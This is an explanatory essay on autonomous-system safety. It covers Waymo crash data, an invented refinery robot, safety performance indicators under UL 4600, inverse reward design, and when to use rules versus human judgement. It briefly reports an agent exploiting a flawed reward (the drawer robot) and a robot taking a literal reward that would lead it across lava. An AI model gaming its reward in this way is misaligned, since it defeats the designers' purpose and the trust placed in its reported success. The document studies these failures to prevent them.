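Waymo's crash reports show a weakness in a good record. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the others also seemed to be somebody else's fault. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it was almost always by stopping in a bad place or staying there too long.

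The breakdown by crash type is consistent with this. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, so stopping in bad places may explain only a little of the difference. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, so any harm from the stops hasn't made Waymos worse than human drivers in this respect.

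A low crash rate also depends on unusual conditions staying as rare as they were during the period it covers. Dark traffic signals contribute little to a yearly average, but on the night of the San Francisco blackout they were all over the city.

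## Changing the procedure after a gap is found

Suppose investigators at the refinery establish that the robot's round would have worked if the picture of the eleventh gauge had shown its reading. The company still has to choose among at least five kinds of repair.

| Repair | At the refinery | What it needs | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | The robot reports any gauge the software can't read | Someone who understands the failure | The condition named in the rule | A different condition arises, or the rule conflicts with an older one |
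| Narrow the conditions of operation | The robot makes no rounds during a steam leak | A way to tell when the conditions no longer hold | Any failure that happens only in the excluded conditions | Conditions change during a round, or nobody does the robot's work |
| Monitor the assumption | A printed test card beside each gauge shows whether the camera has a clear view | An assumption that people have written down and can measure | Failures of that assumption, often before any harm | The monitor has the same blind spot as the procedure, or nobody responds |
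| Check the outcome independently | A wired pressure sensor raises its own alarm | Separate evidence about the outcome | Missed overpressures, whatever their cause | Both routes depend on the same part |
| Hand the decision to a person | A technician examines every doubtful picture | People with time, information and authority | Cases that need judgement | Requests pile up, or the answer is wrong |

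The repairs differ in how much people have to foresee. A rule covers a failure that people already understand. To add a monitor, they have to name the assumption it checks, but they do not have to list everything that could make that assumption false. For example, a test card becomes illegible to the camera whether the cause is steam, smoke or a dirty lens. A pressure sensor wired to the control room requires even less foresight, because it responds to high pressure whatever went wrong with the robot.

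The sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the robots do. In the invented fleet, the robots missed 60 of 200 overpressures, or 30%. If a wired sensor misses 2%, independently of the robots, both miss $0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.6\%$, or about one a year. But if both alarms travel over a network that is down 1% of the time, outages alone would block both alarms for about two overpressures a year. Cost is another limit, since a company that wired a sensor to every vessel might not need the robots.

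Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest repair. Waymo did this when it kept its cars away from roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a final remedy. The weakness, as Koopman (2025) explains in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, is that a safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, applies to a specific operating environment. He therefore asks who or what handles a departure from it. The robot would face such a departure if steam started leaking halfway through its round. Cancelling the round could also leave vessels unwatched when they most need watching. In the invented fleet, 10% of missions with an unreadable picture missed an overpressure, whereas only 2% of all missions involved an overpressure, perhaps because the same fault often causes both the leak and the pressure.

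A person can deal with cases that no rule covers, but Krentsel and colleagues warn that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare people for them. They suggest escalating to a person when plausible readings of the requirements call for different actions, or when a case is unlike any that people have judged before. They also suggest asking for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's recommendation. At the refinery, the technician would write down a reading before seeing the software's guess. None of this helps if requests arrive faster than people can answer them, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

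When an agent has learned to exploit a flawed reward, the reward itself needs repair. For the drawer robot, this meant re-rendering the pictures. A check before training could have revealed the flaw.

### Indicators that act as alarms on assumptions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes monitoring routine. Its current edition dates from March 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions mining, agricultural and maintenance vehicles and light drones, so the standard is relevant to a mobile inspection robot. The standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address, but UL states that it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, so developers have to choose and defend their own thresholds.

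ANSI/UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, or SPIs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity and a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs revision. Ride smoothness, which may matter to passengers, is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) attaches indicators to assumptions as well as claims, which can expose edge cases that the original argument left out.

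For the fogged gauge, the company could write:

- **Claim:** unreadable gauges cause at most one missed overpressure per 1,000 missions.
- **Assumption:** the pictures nearly always show the readings.
- **Metric:** the share of the month's missions in which the software couldn't read at least one gauge.
- **Threshold:** 1%.

The threshold comes from the incident records. A tenth of the missions with an unreadable picture missed their purpose, so if $u$ is the share of missions with such a picture, the claim requires

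$$0.1\,u \le 0.001, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le 1\%.$$

The fleet completes every step of about 800 missions a month, so the alarm sounds at the ninth mission in a month with an unreadable gauge. Before the repair there were about 25 such missions a month, so the alarm would typically have sounded after 11 days. By then the company could have expected about one missed overpressure, compared with 30 over the whole year. If the true share of such missions were only 0.5%, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months.

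This is a leading indicator because it can give warning before a loss, whereas a lagging indicator counts the losses themselves. Here the company would expect 0.8 missed overpressures a month at the tolerated rate and 2.5 at the real one, and it could not reliably tell the two rates apart from a single month's count. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

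An SPI tests whether the safety argument still holds for the fleet, whereas the rule that reports each unreadable gauge sends a technician to one vessel tonight. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A single incident may fall within that budget, and only the fleet's history can show whether there are too many.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within bounds. If the software mistakes a reflection on the fogged glass for the needle, it records a reading and the count of unreadable gauges doesn't rise. The company could add a second indicator that compares a sample of the robot's readings with a technician's. Ratiu and colleagues also propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the indicators. One of these goes off when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator.

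According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an indicator in a qualitative safety argument can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so months without an alarm do not directly raise confidence in the claim. With a quantitative method, those months can raise confidence. An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from lower speeds and geographical limits to grounding the fleet, as well as changes to the software and the safety case. They accept that any of these may come too late.

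### Treating a written reward as evidence

Indicators detect a false assumption once a robot is at work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method intended to make the robot cautious before it acts on such an assumption. The method treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, not as a definition of success in every situation.

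In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward doesn't account for lava. If the robot then encounters lava in the real world and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight across.

Suppose the reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ might count the cells of each terrain. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind, but writes $\tilde w$ after considering the training maps $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes a robot takes on those maps when it follows $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour on the training maps:

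$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

A large $\beta$ represents a designer who is good at this. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of the weights $w$ before the robot receives the written reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written, so that weights don't become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly.

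No training map contains lava, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for every alternative reward in $\tilde Z(w)$. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the fraction, and the written reward provides no evidence about it, even if the designer entered a zero for lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the lava's weight may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut through one lava cell avoids four points of travel penalty, and the true lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut saves four points but could lose ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning.

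In the simulated experiments, lava covered 5% of each test map. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even with only raw sensor data and no feature that identified lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

In the refinery case, the method would treat "photograph each gauge" as an instruction written for clear air. In clear air, a robot would do the same thing whether it was told to photograph each gauge or to obtain each reading, so it can't tell from the written instruction which one the company meant. A robot that considered both meanings possible would have a reason to ask for help in the fog.

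The inference can't recover a purpose that no candidate reward expresses, so the designers would have had to include "obtain each reading" among the possibilities. Worst-case planning also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. In one version of the planner, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which may be fine beside lava but not in front of an ambulance. The simulations relied on simple rewards, repeated planning and a simple model of how designers make mistakes.

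### What later work has done on robots

Later researchers have made rewards easier to write and taught robots to ask about what their teachers left out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the original method and notes that the possible true rewards need not be the same as the rewards a designer can write. A designer could therefore write a simple reward while the robot considers richer ones.

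Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and combined these as evidence about one true reward. In tests on a grid world and a simulated seven-jointed arm that moved near a person and a vase, people took on average 51% less time than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. The results also had 70% less regret, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable reward in new environments. But the researchers showed participants the motion to produce, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. The robot also planned with the average of the inferred rewards, which gives up the caution that protected the robot from lava.

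In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), a ground robot in a 3-D simulation learned from demonstrations instead of a written reward, and avoided terrain it was very uncertain about.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also begins with demonstrations. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The method sorts the task's features into three groups: those the demonstrations covered well, those they neglected, and those that don't matter. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. From this corrected starting point, the robot shows the person two motions that differ in the neglected features,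 explains what to compare, and asks which is better. In simulation, the corrected starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the corrected starting point and the explanations helped.

Merker and colleagues also had a physical Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen, but the reported gains come from the simulations and the user study. Their method needs a list of candidate features, so a robot can't ask about fog unless it is listed. A language model helps identify irrelevant features, and if it wrongly labels one irrelevant, the robot will ask little about it. None of these studies tests inverse reward design itself on a physical robot, so its value there is unproven.

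### The assurance–revision loop

Krentsel and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, developers or AI agents revise an implementation until the check accepts it, while the requirements, the assumed world and the check stay fixed. No amount of work inside that loop corrects a requirement that was wrong from the start. The outer loop, which they call the assurance–revision loop, starts when evidence weakens confidence in the system. It has five steps, which at the refinery might go like this:

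1. **Preserve the evidence.** The company keeps the night's pictures, the software's output and the record of the leak, so that engineers can reproduce the failure.
2. **Decide what has to change.** Engineers ask whether the fault lies in the robot's software, the procedure, the assumed world, the check or a safeguard around the robot.
3. **Revise it.** They add the rule about unreadable gauges, list clear air as an assumption, and make the check reject a picture without a reading.
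4. **Run the inner loop again.** Developers change the software until it passes the revised check.
5. **Release it gradually.** A few robots use the new procedure while technicians read the same gauges. The company decides in advance what would make it stop, and tests that it can go back to the old arrangement.

The second step determines whether the repair lasts, because a better camera is useless if correct alarms still go to a weekly report.

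Krentsel and colleagues want each repair to produce a "lesson" that links a class of failures to a fix. A lesson has an owner, a scope, supporting evidence and tests of whether it still works. People should retire it when its assumptions no longer hold. For example, a company might tell its robots to take every picture three times because of a faulty camera. If the company keeps the rule after replacing the camera, every round takes longer for no benefit.

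The loop is a proposal assembled from established engineering practices, and Krentsel and colleagues don't report testing it as a whole. It can't start if nobody records the harm, and a wrong diagnosis in the second step can lead to a useless repair in the other three. Waymo's repeated recalls over closed freeway lanes show that a company can release revised software and still have the same kind of failure.

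### Whether anyone can certify a gap closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open world. To check the requirement gap, people could judge every possible behaviour in advance, but there are too many. A model could predict their judgements instead, but it might match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case. Checking the model gap leads to a regress, because proving that the assumed world leaves out nothing important would require a complete description of the real world. That description would be another assumed world that somebody has to check.

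The argument is persuasive, but it sets a demanding standard. Krentsel and colleagues count the requirement gap as closed only if the requirements permit *exactly* the behaviour that people would accept. Safety requires only that everything permitted is acceptable, so a very cautious procedure can forbid many harmless actions and still be safe. Such caution works for a factory arm that can freeze whenever a sensor reading looks odd. It fails for a robot whose inaction does harm, such as a car that blocks an ambulance or a refinery robot that leaves a gauge unread.

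Because their claim exempts bounded problems, much of the disagreement is about how open a particular workplace is.

Engineers at a closed, instrumented site can enforce some assumptions instead of hoping they hold. Suppose a proof about a robot arm assumes that nobody is within reach while it moves. The site puts a fence round the arm and fits the gate with a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens. Somebody could still be inside when the gate closes, so the engineers add a scanner that covers the floor. The proof now depends on the switch, the scanner and the power cut-off, which staff can test every morning. Testing these is much easier than predicting where people will walk. If the arm's plan comes from an automatic search, the engineers can also bar plans that would make the assumptions false.

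A proof is valuable under these conditions because it covers every case the assumptions allow, including combinations no tester would try. If the proof was sound and the software matched it but something still goes wrong, investigators know that either an assumption was false or the formula did not express the purpose. Krentsel and colleagues partly agree, noting that digital hardware has precisely defined inputs, states and interfaces, which can narrow the model gap substantially, though heat and manufacturing variation remain outside the usual model.

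Enforced assumptions need to be checked again after every change to the system, because a fence keeps strangers out but doesn't stop the owner from changing the system. Amazon's drones, for example, crashed at a closed test range after a software update. Ratiu and colleagues explain that UL 4600 has a related requirement. Developers must consider whether a software update also requires new indicators, and must link each indicator's data to the configuration that produced it.

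In a well-designed robot cell, the claim that gaps can't be certified closed matters little in practice for a narrow property such as "the arm never moves while someone is within reach". The refinery is somewhere in between, because the company controls the lens, the lighting and the route, but not when a valve will leak.

### Detailed rules or discretion

After each incident, a company may be tempted to add another rule. Rules are useful because a regulator can read them before deployment and an investigator can compare them with what the robot did. But somebody has to check each new rule against all the existing ones. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

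AI researchers met this problem in expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' judgement as explicit rules. Krentsel and colleagues recount that even rules written by experts became inconsistent, interacted unpredictably and cost a lot to maintain. Waymo's rules about clearing the way for buses and staying stopped for them clashed similarly, though a reviewer could have found each rule sensible.

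Some situations are also hard to cover with written rules. Tandon and colleagues note that a police officer can overrule a traffic signal, stop cars in the middle of an intersection or send them through a lane they wouldn't normally use. Human drivers work out what the officer wants from uniforms, gestures, eye contact and the wider scene. A rule to obey the officer would still leave most of this interpretation to judgement.

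Safety researchers use "work as imagined" for a job as its written procedure describes it, and "work as done" for what people do in practice. Suppose technicians read the refinery's gauges before the robot arrived. Their instructions said only "read each gauge", but they also wiped the glass when steam fogged it, which nobody had needed to write down. A company that programs the robot from the written instructions would leave out the wiping without noticing. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about software: experienced developers use their knowledge of an organisation to compensate for omissions in the requirements. Watching technicians for a week before automating their round could therefore reveal missing requirements before an accident does.

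What people actually do can also be worse than what the written rules require, as when the Uber operator in Tempe looked away from the road.

Discretion is harder to verify because a robot's judgement may change with small details of the scene. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot's judgement fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Those trials cover only the mix of situations in the test, and a software update may require repeating them. *When Stopping Fails* describes a draft standard, IEEE P3474, that takes this approach. The draft proposes representative encounters between people and autonomous systems, and ways to measure whether the system behaves as people expect. The result depends on which encounters the testers choose.

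A company can combine the two by using rules to limit what a robot may decide for itself. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that an agent take only reversible actions when nobody is available to settle a question, and that irreversible ones require explicit approval. The refinery robot could then retake a picture, try another angle or wait for the steam to clear, but it could not touch a valve without permission. An auditor would have a short list of limits to examine, and a wired pressure sensor could show whether the robot's choices achieved their purpose.

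It is hard to decide which physical actions are reversible. If the vessel is over its limit, waiting ten minutes for the steam to clear leaves everyone at the plant unaware of the problem for that time, even though the wait looks harmless because the robot can still take its picture afterwards.
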